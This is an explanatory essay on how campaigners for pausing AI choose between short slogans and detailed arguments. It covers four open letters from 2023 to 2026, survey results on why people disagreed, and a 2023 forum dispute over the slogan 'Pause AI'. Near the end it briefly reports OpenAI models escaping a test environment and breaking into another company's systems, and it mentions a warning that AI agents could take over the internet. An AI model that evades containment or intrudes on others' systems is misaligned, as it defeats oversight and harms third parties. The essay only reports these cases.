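# Simple messages or full arguments: how advocates of slowing AI have tried to persuade the public and their critics

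## The choice between a short message and a full argument

A pause in AI development is a halt to work on the most capable AI systems. One company can pause alone, one state can require companies in its territory to pause, or many states can agree to a pause by treaty. Campaigners have been asking for a pause since 2023 and have disagreed for just as long about how to ask. Some want a message that a stranger can understand at a glance, such as a slogan or a single sentence. Others think a demand this large must include reasons, conditions and answers to objections.

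Advocates of slowing AI fear superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than humans at essentially every intellectual task. Engineers train AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, and nobody has a reliable method for giving a system exactly the goals its makers intended. Researchers call a system with other goals misaligned, and people might be unable to outwit a misaligned superintelligence or switch it off. Extinction risk is the possibility that AI kills all humans. Existential risk also includes a future in which people survive but permanently lose control. Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. In an undated flyer, the protest group PauseAI acknowledges this disagreement and names the AI researcher Yann LeCun as a dissenter, but argues that ignoring the experts who do warn of extinction would be "stunningly reckless".

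### What a pause would stop

In October 2024, PauseAI (2024) proposed a halt to training any AI system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, until people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. A system would count as more powerful if it had more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, or if its developers expected it to outperform GPT-4. Every member state of the United Nations would sign a treaty. A new agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, would approve large training runs, and inspectors would look for secret ones by tracking chips, monitoring energy use and visiting data centres. Narrow systems, such as software that reads medical images for signs of cancer, would be exempt. In a February 2025 version, PauseAI (2025) referred to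 "the most powerful general AI systems" instead of systems more powerful than GPT-4.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would ban superintelligence in the United States. It would also pause the development of advanced AI there until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

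Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, took a still smaller step that autumn. It postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) called this a pause on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called it a delay, and so did the news site Axios in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

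It matters which of these a speaker means. In that same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026), he wrote about a week later, on 6 December, that the United States should not pause alone but that a global pause including China was worth attempting, though he rated the chances "very low". Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, gave the condition as a freeze that others can verify. In November, Amodei had given three reasons against a pause, and only one of them, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, no longer applies if China joins. The other two (AI's benefits, and his belief that companies can build it safely) count against any pause. People can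 therefore quote him accurately on either side.

### Who asks, and who objects

PauseAI works mostly through volunteers and street protest, and its numbers are modest. PauseAI Deutschland counted about 90 people at a rally in Berlin on 1 November (*Vor dem Digital-Gipfel*, 2026). Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* reports that hundreds marched with PauseAI UK in London later that month. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* opens with that protest and discusses whether the cause needs a mass following.

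The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, turned from technical work to policy and communications. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI said it aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, worldwide. It wants humanity to build superintelligence eventually, once people know how to do so safely. MIRI leaves protests to others. ControlAI, a campaign group, briefs legislators directly and reports having briefed more than 300 in four countries. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the best-known open letter calling for a pause in March 2023.

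By 2026 other organizations had joined these groups. Trade union bodies, an actors' union and a congress of Christian leaders endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI. On 20 October protesters across the United States demanded a freeze on AI, and KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) covered a rally outside OpenAI's headquarters. The partners in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* included a nurses' union, the Women's March and the climate group Sunrise Movement.

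Critics object for different reasons, so an argument that answers one may not persuade another. Some AI researchers, including LeCun, do not accept that the danger is real. Companies mostly object that a slowdown is not feasible and that the world would forgo AI's benefits. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argued that if the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". Policy analysts worry about how a campaign affects lawmaking. The commentator Anton Leicht thinks existential risk should be the movement's central concern, but he opposes building a popular movement partly because he expects a broad coalition to drop that concern.

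Some people who work on AI safety also reject the remedy, though they share much of the worry. Amodei, who has worked on AI risk since 2016, belongs in this group as well as among the companies. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, is a milder example. He praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but declined to endorse their ban, and asked for "a more measured approach".

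### The policy debate in late 2026

In September 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies took up what had been a fringe argument for slowing AI. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Amodei had called for an immediate slowdown, warning that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceXAI's Elon Musk publicly agreed with him. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya responded that Amodei was making a case for concentrating power in Anthropic.

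President Trump, by contrast, repeated at the United Nations his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI, days before hosting the companies. On 29 September he and six AI firms signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Amodei's November essay went further than the accord, outlining a law that would require risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators working within the companies, limit how far AI may speed up its own improvement, and govern the pace of the most advanced work. Such a law would regulate the speed of development but fall well short of what PauseAI or MIRI want.

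Two terms from political strategy help describe what the campaigners are trying to change. The Overton window is the range of positions that people can hold in public without political harm at a given time. MIRI wrote in 2024 that it wanted to "shatter" this window rather than shift it, and two years later members of Congress were proposing to ban superintelligence. Salience is how important people consider an issue compared with others, whichever side they take. When salience is low, a majority can support a policy while hardly anyone lets it decide their vote. PauseAI cites polls in which 64 to 69 per cent of Americans support a pause, but in a 2025 Seismic Foundation poll cited by Transformer, existential risk ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group.

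### Four decisions that people run together

Disputes about messaging usually involve at least four separate choices. The obvious one is how much detail to give. Simplifying means keeping the main claim but leaving out detail, conditions or mechanism. For example, "Superintelligence could kill everyone, so governments should ban it" omits how the deaths would happen and how anyone would enforce the ban, but someone who believes the full argument can say it in good faith.

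Simplifying a message is different from softening it, which means publicly stating a weaker claim or demand than the speaker believes is right. MIRI accuses other organisations of softening. It wrote that many of their staff agree with MIRI in private but offer a "watered-down version" in public. MIRI refuses to do this, but it is willing to simplify. Its 2024 plans included a short book for general readers, with the nuance moved to a separate online reference.

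Campaigners also have to choose which harm to mention first. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that concerns about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres will draw a crowd to a protest, but talk of extinction will not. A speaker who opens with jobs can still go on to explain the risk of extinction without understating it, but softens the message by leaving it out.

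The last choice is who speaks. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence about extinction, drew its force from the experts who signed it. John Sherman, a former television producer who now campaigns on AI risk, would rather have "regular people" talking in their own communities. Speakers bring risks that no editor can remove from the text. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to engage the public and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. (He said he regretted the language and had meant shutting them down.)

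ControlAI's statements for legislators show that a short message can make either a modest or a strong demand. In the British version, a three-paragraph text titled *Campaign Statement*, ControlAI cites the experts' warning about extinction and then asks only that the government keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". ControlAI goes further in Washington, where it tells members of Congress that the world needs to prohibit superintelligence. The Canadian version, also titled *Campaign Statement*, is about as short as the British one, but in it ControlAI asks Canada to negotiate an international regime to prohibit superintelligent AI.

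*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of MIRI's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is both long and stark. It sets out treaty language with explanatory notes, and its preamble names human extinction as the thing to prevent. The mechanism is explicit and the demands are substantial. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on such a treaty, the speaker spent most of the time explaining why the design should work.

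### The case for simplifying

The argument for a short message runs roughly as follows.

1. Attention is scarce. Most people will give the subject a few minutes at most, and ControlAI finds that most lawmakers have never heard of superintelligent AI or its risks.
2. Elected politicians respond to salience. They act on what they think their constituents care about, and an issue that ranks low can wait, whatever the polls show.
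3. A message raises salience only if many people can understand it, remember it and repeat it.
4. Detail can follow later, for those who want it and for those who have to draft the law.
5. So campaigners should lead with the short message.

MIRI and Transformer both rely on the second premise. ControlAI gives an example, crediting its support among more than 100 British lawmakers partly to the thousands of messages they received from the public. For the fourth premise, MIRI describes a cycle in which someone first hears of AI risk on a talk show or social media, looks it up, finds a book or website, and then follows the news with a better understanding. The Sanders–Casar bill applies a similar order to legislation, with the pause coming first and the new department writing the rules afterwards.

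The premises give no reason to soften the message. They support a short demand for a worldwide ban just as well as a short demand for better regulation. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* describes the group's meetings with lawmakers as direct and "without mincing words".

### The case for detail

The opposing argument starts from the people who stand between the public and a decision.

1. Decision-makers rely on specialists. A legislator who cannot judge a claim about AI will ask someone who can.
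2. Specialists notice errors and missing conditions, and visible errors cost a campaign credibility even where its main claim is right.
3. Other people will fill in a vague demand. They may turn it into a policy that does little, or one that does harm.
4. So campaigners should work out the full argument, and their answers to informed critics, before they seek mass support.

MIRI accepts the first premise but also wants a mass audience. It wrote that some policymakers lack the background to verify its claims, so it has to reach their advisers too, especially those with experience in national security. It also said it wants technical people to look for its mistakes and put it "on trial", because only they can hold it to a high standard.

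Leicht supports the second premise, arguing that the movement's best assets are its credibility with experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular campaign could ruin both. He also supports the third, because measures that rally a crowd, such as a moratorium on data centres, do not necessarily make good policy. PauseAI itself warns that a pause can backfire if governments implement it badly. MIRI similarly worries that ordinary bargaining will weaken strong legislation into "ineffective compromises", but it wants to prevent this by getting policymakers to understand the danger fully, which takes both bluntness and explanation.

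The case for short messages and the case for full arguments are more compatible than their supporters tend to admit. Someone can believe both that attention is scarce and that legislators listen to specialists. The conflict is over timing. Advocates who start with a simple message have to supply the details before specialists make up their minds and before someone else drafts the bill, while those who work out the full argument first are relying on the public to still be listening when it is ready.

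## Open letters, from a page of detail to a single sentence

Every clause in an open letter is a possible reason not to sign it. Four letters about slowing AI, released between March 2023 and July 2026, handled this problem differently. The first ran to nearly 600 words, the next two to 22 and 30, and the latest to about 150. They also differed in what they asked for, from a six-month halt to no policy at all.

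### The pause letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but not to pause AI development in general. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include every key developer, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, companies and outside experts would write shared safety protocols. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic media, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research.

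Despite this detail, the letter did not define "more powerful", explain how anyone would verify the pause, or say what should happen if the protocols were not ready after six months. The body of the letter did not use the word "extinction", though it asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Kahn (2023) counted more than 1,100 names when the letter came out, and by early May there were 27,565. Some of the early signatures were false. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, pranksters had signed for Yann LeCun and Xi Jinping.

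The sharpest reply came from researchers the letter had cited. Its first footnote, on the risks of AI, begins with a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", which criticised ever-larger language models and the harms they cause. On 31 March the paper's listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, published a joint statement. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, which they had proposed themselves, but wrote that these were "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype" (quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). Gebru's research institute, DAIR, summarised their position in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*: the harms of AI are already here, they result from what people and corporations do, and regulators should concentrate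 on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. The four were also "dismayed" at how many computing professionals had signed a letter from a "longtermist" organisation, one that gives great weight to the distant future (reproduced in Axbom, 2023).

Their complaint was about emphasis, and the sensible recommendations further down the page did not address it. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made a similar point. In Fortune's (2023) summary, they thought the signatories had dwelt on speculative threats and proposed nothing against present ones such as careless misinformation, unpaid use of artists' work and leaks of personal data. "Nothing" is too strong, because the letter did propose watermarks and liability rules, but most people who heard about the letter heard about the pause, and few are likely to have read that far.

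The threshold drew two objections. Mitchell told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, according to *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Spinellis argued in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* that the threshold would hold OpenAI in place while its competitors, some of which employed signatories, caught up.

The Future of Life Institute answered in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published the same day as the Stochastic Parrots statement. It suggested measuring a system's power by the computation used in training, but gave no figure. PauseAI's proposal of October 2024 later set a limit of 10^25 operations. The length of the pause was harder to defend. The institute told people who feared that other countries would overtake the United States that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. But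 six months was also too short for the pause's own purpose, since the institute conceded, to people who asked what could be achieved in that time, that the necessary coordination would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

Another objection concerned enforcement. Bernoff, a writer who critiqued the letter line by line, pointed to its many passive sentences about what should happen, which didn't identify who should do it. He expected an international agreement to take about a decade and called the letter "purely symbolic". Its defenders could accept much of that, because the institute had said it hoped the letter would channel political will, which a symbolic letter can do.

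The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz declined to sign the letter because he found it deeply flawed, but he was glad that it existed. By October 2025 he thought that had been a mistake. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he wrote that opponents had used the letter for years to attack anyone worried about advanced AI, by assuming that all such people wanted a pause in 2023 or want one now. The argument had lost the letter's qualifications about which systems to pause and for how long, leaving only the word "pause", which also became part of the slogan "Pause AI".

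### Twenty-two words in May 2023

Two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety tried a text with almost nothing to qualify. The signatories of its *Statement on AI Risk* declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and set that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. They named no law, agency, deadline or mechanism by which AI might kill people. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. In it the Center for AI Safety explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts shared that concern. (Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that the others know it too.)

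Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the *New York Times* that the statement was kept short to unite experts who might disagree about specifics, according to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*. It succeeded in this, as the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed, and none of them is among the prominent names on the pause letter. Meta's leaders did not sign. The center also confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), and so avoided a false signature like Xi Jinping's on the pause letter.

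The statement set no threshold or deadline for critics to attack, so they turned to the signatories' motives. Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*, and said that talk of hypothetical risks distracted regulators from the concrete harms of AI today. A writer for Tech Policy Press objected that nobody can disprove a claim about something that does not exist yet, and found the timing suspicious because Sam Altman of OpenAI had just suggested that European regulation might force his company to leave Europe. This suspicion was easy to hold because the statement proposed no policy, so chief executives could sign it without giving anything up.

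Critics raised the objection about present harms against both the 600-word letter and the 22-word one. The shorter letter left out the proposals that had prompted the objections about the threshold and enforcement, so critics no longer raised those.

### Why some Americans disagreed

Those critics were professionals, but Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, studied how ordinary Americans reacted to the 22-word statement. In an initial survey, 59 per cent agreed with it and 26 per cent disagreed. To learn why people disagreed, the organisation recruited a new sample of 1,101 American adults through Prolific, an online panel, asked whether they agreed and had them explain their answer in their own words. This time 342 people disagreed. One researcher assigned each of their explanations to one or more themes, and another reviewed the coding.

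| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| AI will remain under human control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

The most common objection to the statement was that other problems mattered more. Hardly anyone objected that it sounded like science fiction, which campaigners often worry about. The drafters gave the risk weight by setting AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, but they also invited readers to rank the three, and many respondents did so explicitly. Others brought up climate change, which the drafters had left out. Respondents younger than the median age were much more likely to say that other problems mattered more (43.3 per cent, against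 27.8 per cent of the older half), but this was an exploratory finding that the researchers wanted larger studies to confirm.

Someone who ranks AI below nuclear war may still want governments to regulate it, so some of this disagreement may have been with the comparison rather than the cause. The study cannot show how much, because Rethink Priorities tested no version without the comparison. It also did not weight the sample to match the population, and it warned that people's stated reasons may be rationalisations of a view they hold for other reasons. The percentages describe only those who disagreed, so the 36 per cent who put other problems first were about 11 per cent of the whole sample.

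### A prohibition with two conditions

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement about a twentieth as long as its letter calling for a six-month pause, but with a much larger demand. The *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until both scientists broadly agreed that it would be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported going ahead. A context paragraph above the demand praised innovative AI tools and listed concerns from economic obsolescence to human extinction. The statement did not specify who would enforce the prohibition, what a law would count as superintelligence, or who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus.

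The signatories ranged from Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton to the Trump ally Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety in its newsletter. The number of signatures later reached 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the institute, has said that the early signatories had different reasons for signing. Mullen saw a loss of control as a threat to national security, others feared that workers would come to depend on handouts, and religious leaders objected on grounds of human dignity. A text that spelled out one of these reasons might well have lost signatories who held the others.

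Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thought the signatories had asked for something undefined. He argued online that any concrete version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign", because preventing superintelligence everywhere would take a worrying degree of global control. He and Tegmark then debated the question in November on Liron Shapira's podcast, and Shapira published the transcript as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*.

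Ball argued there that a ban would need a law defining what was banned, and that any workable definition would also cover systems people want, such as one that solves the outstanding problems in mathematics, speeds up science and reasons about law better than any lawyer. Ball expected such a system by about 2030 and thought it would not necessarily be dangerous. Legislators would therefore end up banning whichever model two generations ahead frightened them. Nobody could then meet the condition for lifting the ban, because researchers have to build much of a system to find out whether it is safe. The government would have to license a favoured group to build it, giving that group a monopoly, which Ball considered a danger in itself.

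The first of Tegmark's two answers was that a law need not define superintelligence. Companies would have to show independent experts that a powerful system's risks were acceptably small, as drug makers must show the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). His example was thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects. He said a rule against medicines that cause babies to be born without limbs would have been a poor safeguard, because the next drug might damage the kidneys, and it was better to make the company measure all the side effects. Ball replied that this was a licensing regime and not a ban, and that people whose jobs or businesses were under threat would use such a regulator to block useful AI.

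Tegmark also defended the statement's vague wording, calling the vagueness "not a bug, but a feature". He compared it to the campaign against child pornography, in which people broadly agreed that the law should forbid it before experts worked out definitions such as the age at which childhood ends. That consensus created the political will, and the statement was supposed to do the same for superintelligence.

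This is a persuasive account of how laws come about, and it refutes the idea that nobody may demand a ban without drafting one. It is a weaker answer to the objection that different people will hear different demands. Zvi, who signed the statement, took it to mean that no reasonable version would much affect AI development for the next few years if its opponents were right about how far off superintelligence was. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called it a "Stop AI" letter. When pressed for a mechanism, Tegmark defended a regulator modelled on the FDA, which few readers would have guessed from the word "prohibition". Ball remarked at the end that Tegmark had spent little time defending the actual statement.

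Ball wrote online that he would have kept quiet if the signatories had simply said "we shouldn't do this ever". He objected to the condition for lifting the ban, "until proven safe". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, was surprised because he imagined the drafters had added the clause as a concession to people like Ball. Zvi doubted that Ball would have stayed silent. Ball based the last part of his argument on the clause, which sounds moderate but commits its supporters to a test that somebody has to be able to pass.

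### From individuals to organisations

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* drew similarly broad support in March 2026. Its website lists more than 40 endorsing organisations and describes it as a declaration for "keeping humans in charge of artificial intelligence". The endorsers include the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the Progressive Democrats of America, teachers' and actors' unions, and groups that campaign for children's safety online. These groups can all support human control because someone can worry about who is in charge of AI without believing that it might kill everyone.

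Organisations bring members, staff and lobbyists, which most individual signatories don't. But endorsing the declaration did not commit them to a particular remedy. The Alliance for Secure AI endorsed it, and six months later its leader, Brendan Steinhauser, declined to endorse the ban proposed by Sanders and Casar.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

In the fourth text, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of the leading AI developers warned that automating AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace" this work. The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026),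 and the programmer Simon Willison later recorded 1,324. They included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The employees did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi praised the drafting and identified the choices that had made so many signatures possible. The drafters separated preparing for a slowdown from starting one, wrote "pace" where earlier campaigners had written "pause", and did not spell out the existential threat, so people could sign even if they thought a slowdown premature. Zvi also cited Andrew Trask, who had used LinkedIn staff numbers to calculate that almost 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3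 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's.

Nate Soares of MIRI, who had signed both of the Future of Life Institute's letters, went through the employees' new letter clause by clause and concluded that it was "softpedaling". The employees began by saying that AI could help create a much better future but that this was "not guaranteed". Soares wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapse, the authorities would close it, and nobody would open a joint statement with the bridge's benefits for commuters. He thought "emerging risks" could mean anything from today's security failures to the replacement of humanity. He wanted the employees to say that society may need the option to stop before automated research "accelerates out of control". Zvi also preferred that sentence, but thought many people would not have signed a letter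 that included the word "stop".

Some signatories published stronger views beside the shared text, so they plainly were not saying less than they believed. The website carries dozens of personal comments. In one, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, wrote that people might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. The shared text went as far as over a thousand people could agree on. The comments let individuals go further, but readers who saw only the shared text would not have known that some did.

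By the next day, some news coverage had changed the request again. Fortune (2026) reported accurately that the employees wanted tools to slow AI down if that ever became necessary. But the headline and opening sentence of ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN wire report, left out that condition, which had won the letter its signatures.

### Whether fewer words mean fewer objections

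Shorter letters are not necessarily easier for critics to accept. Dean Ball opposed the 30-word statement but signed the employees' letter, which was five times as long. He explained that he did not know whether a slowdown would be necessary, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan for one. This fits what he had told Tegmark in the debate, that he would have been open to a request for investigation or for guarantees from the companies. Other circumstances may also have influenced his decision to sign. By July 2026 he worked for OpenAI, which endorsed the letter, and OpenAI models had just escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems.

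The two shortest texts make a better comparison, because they differ in length by only eight words. Critics of the 2023 statement, which makes no demand, asked who benefited from it. The 2025 statement makes a very large demand, and its critics asked how it would work, much as critics of the pause letter had. The 2025 statement names no threshold, but it still drew questions about one, because Ball supplied his own, GPT-7, and argued against that.

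A shorter letter avoids objections to the proposals it leaves out, as the 22-word statement showed. But when drafters keep a demand and cut only its explanation, critics supply their own. Nobody has shown all four texts to the same readers, so any ranking of their persuasiveness is guesswork.

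## The 2023 dispute over the slogan "Pause AI"

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in 2023, and protesters were soon carrying "Pause AI" placards. Unlike the pause letter of that March, the slogan includes no threshold for which systems to pause and no length of time. Much of the most detailed criticism came from people who also feared advanced AI. They debated the slogan on LessWrong and on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

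### Specificity and correctness

In October 2023 *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, convened by the LessWrong user jacobjacob, brought together two people who shared a worry about AI but felt very differently about protests. Elmore was organising demonstrations for a pause, and Miles explains AI safety on YouTube. Both had recently attended a protest outside Meta's building in San Francisco, where Miles's sign read "Careful Now", partly because he wasn't sure what else he could fully endorse that would fit on a sign.

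Elmore argued that advocacy is close to everyday speech, in which people don't qualify every sentence. When Miles suggested that a group seeking wide support might have to give up some correctness, she answered that it gives up specificity instead. "Pause AI" leaves open how long the pause would last and how it would work, but a less specific statement can still be true. She said that advocates can often push in a general direction without saying exactly where to end up.

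This is a good defence of leaving out the duration and the mechanism, but a weaker one of the word "AI". Leaving out details makes a slogan vague, but saying "AI" when you mean only some AI is wrong, like saying "close the roads" when you mean only the motorways. Miles feared that people would hear a demand to stop all AI development and deployment, which would delay narrow systems that could save many lives. Elmore replied that she thought she did mean development and deployment. About a month earlier, on the Effective Altruism Forum, she had defined a pause as a worldwide, indefinite moratorium on frontier models. Later in the dialogue she described it as holding back artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work) for some decades. The slogan fits all three policies, though they differ.

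Miles himself found AI policy so complicated that he put at least a 20 per cent chance on any given demand making things worse, and shouting for one anyway felt "almost dishonest" to him. Elmore answered that audiences take away a somewhat broader message than the literal demand. When they hear "Pause AI", they conclude that AI is dangerous and that there is a solution they can support. Elmore argued that advocates can be sure of this broader message while being unsure of the policy details.

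The slogan bothered Miles because it left out his own doubt. Omitting that doubt simplifies the message without softening it, and few people who see a placard take it as a statement of certainty. One reader of the dialogue made this point with Wittgenstein's idea of language games, in which people understand that the same words serve different purposes in different settings. The co-organiser Elmore mentioned is a harder case, because he was more confident that advocating a pause was good than that a pause was good. He was campaigning for a policy mainly because of the effects the campaign itself would have, and his audience had no way of knowing that.

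Elmore's claim about what audiences take away is empirical, but neither she nor Miles offered evidence for it. It also works against her in one respect, because if people remember only the broad message, they will forget any limits that come with it, much as opponents of the March letter remembered the pause but not its conditions.

Miles also objected to giving many reasons for a pause. Opponents have to answer or ignore a single strong argument, but if an advocate makes three, they can answer the weakest "and appear to win". He thinks most technology turns out well because it gives people more of what they want, whereas AGI might get more of what it wants. Arguments that would also have applied to the internet encourage people to see AGI as part of an old debate that technology's critics usually lose. Elmore agreed that this mattered to educated, pro-technology listeners. But she pointed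 out that many people don't believe technology has always turned out well, and that there are many reasons for a pause, from lost jobs to AI displacing humanity.

Refuting the argument about jobs does not refute the argument about extinction. Miles was talking about appearances, though, and he is probably right that audiences rarely keep the two arguments separate. The slogan itself avoids this problem because it gives no reasons, but the problem can arise once the speaker starts to explain it.

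### Other ways to spend five words

One participant brought up *You Get About Five Words*, an older LessWrong essay which argues that anyone trying to coordinate thousands of people can expect to get about five words across, however carefully they have worked out the rest. "Pause AI" is two words, and someone half-seriously suggested adding "but not sure". Someone replied that this was a terrible idea, and the participants soon agreed that the extra words would be better used to state a concrete limit than to express general doubt. They considered "Pause Frontier AI", "Pause AGI" and "Pause God-like AI".

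Adding one word to make the slogan "Pause Frontier AI" would have dealt with the scope problem. That wording matches both the definition Elmore had given on the forum and PauseAI's 2024 treaty proposal, which exempts narrow systems. If Elmore was right about audiences, the extra word would not have harmed the broader message. She objected to technical vocabulary and thought that adding qualifiers could confuse people who already had roughly the right idea. The reply was that whether they had the right idea might be the point in dispute. She rather liked "Pause God-like AI", but expected some people to object that no AI could be like a god.

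A reader raised a different problem with qualifiers, arguing that companies would look for gaps in the policy, for example by presenting a very capable general system as technically narrow. The reader thought the benefits of narrow AI were too small to justify that risk. Another disagreed, warning that a cruder message would reduce the movement's support among machine-learning engineers and push politicians towards shallow gestures.

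None of the variants would have helped Miles with his 20 per cent. Adding "frontier" narrows what would be paused, but someone can still doubt that demanding a pause will help. "Careful Now" avoids the problem by making no specific demand. "Pause AGI" best addresses his worry about weak arguments, since it names the one technology he thinks is an exception to the usual pattern.

In her forum post, Elmore had also rejected "Align AI" and "Regulate AI". She argued that alignment is a subtle enough idea that a small misunderstanding could lead to bad policy, including faster development in the name of safety research, and that "Regulate AI" could mean many conflicting things. Regulation is probably more popular than a pause, though. In a 2023 survey, Rethink Priorities estimated that 51 per cent of Americans would support a pause on AI research and 25 per cent would oppose one, while 70 per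 cent thought AI should be regulated in something like the way the FDA regulates drugs and 21 per cent thought it should not. The questions were worded differently, so the gap is only a rough guide, and some of the extra support for regulation may come from its vagueness.

In October 2023 another contributor to the forum recommended that pause campaigners learn from opponents of housebuilding. The most effective such group in England calls itself the Campaign to Protect Rural England, and its members ask for conditions that each sound reasonable but together make building slow and difficult. AI campaigners could similarly demand safety audits, ethics reviews and compensation for displaced workers. Readers replied that successful movements against nuclear power and genetically modified crops had named the technology they opposed. They added that the climate group Extinction Rebellion, by demanding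 net-zero emissions by 2025, had made a British target of 2050 look moderate. The approach also raises the kind of honesty problem Miles had in mind, because a campaigner who wants development to stop but asks only for audits is softening the demand. The slogan "Pause AI" states the aim openly, though it is vague about the method.

Elmore had already tried a more exact demand. The protest at Meta called on the company not to share its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model and let anyone who has them run it. She thought this message was simple, and she gave people places to read a fuller statement. Some people still found the tone too technical, and others disliked it for being activist. On Twitter she was even accused, by implication, of racism, for supposedly claiming that foreign companies couldn't build models as powerful as Meta's. One protest is weak evidence, but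 it suggests that a precise demand can be misunderstood as easily as a vague one.

### The charge that slogans cost credibility

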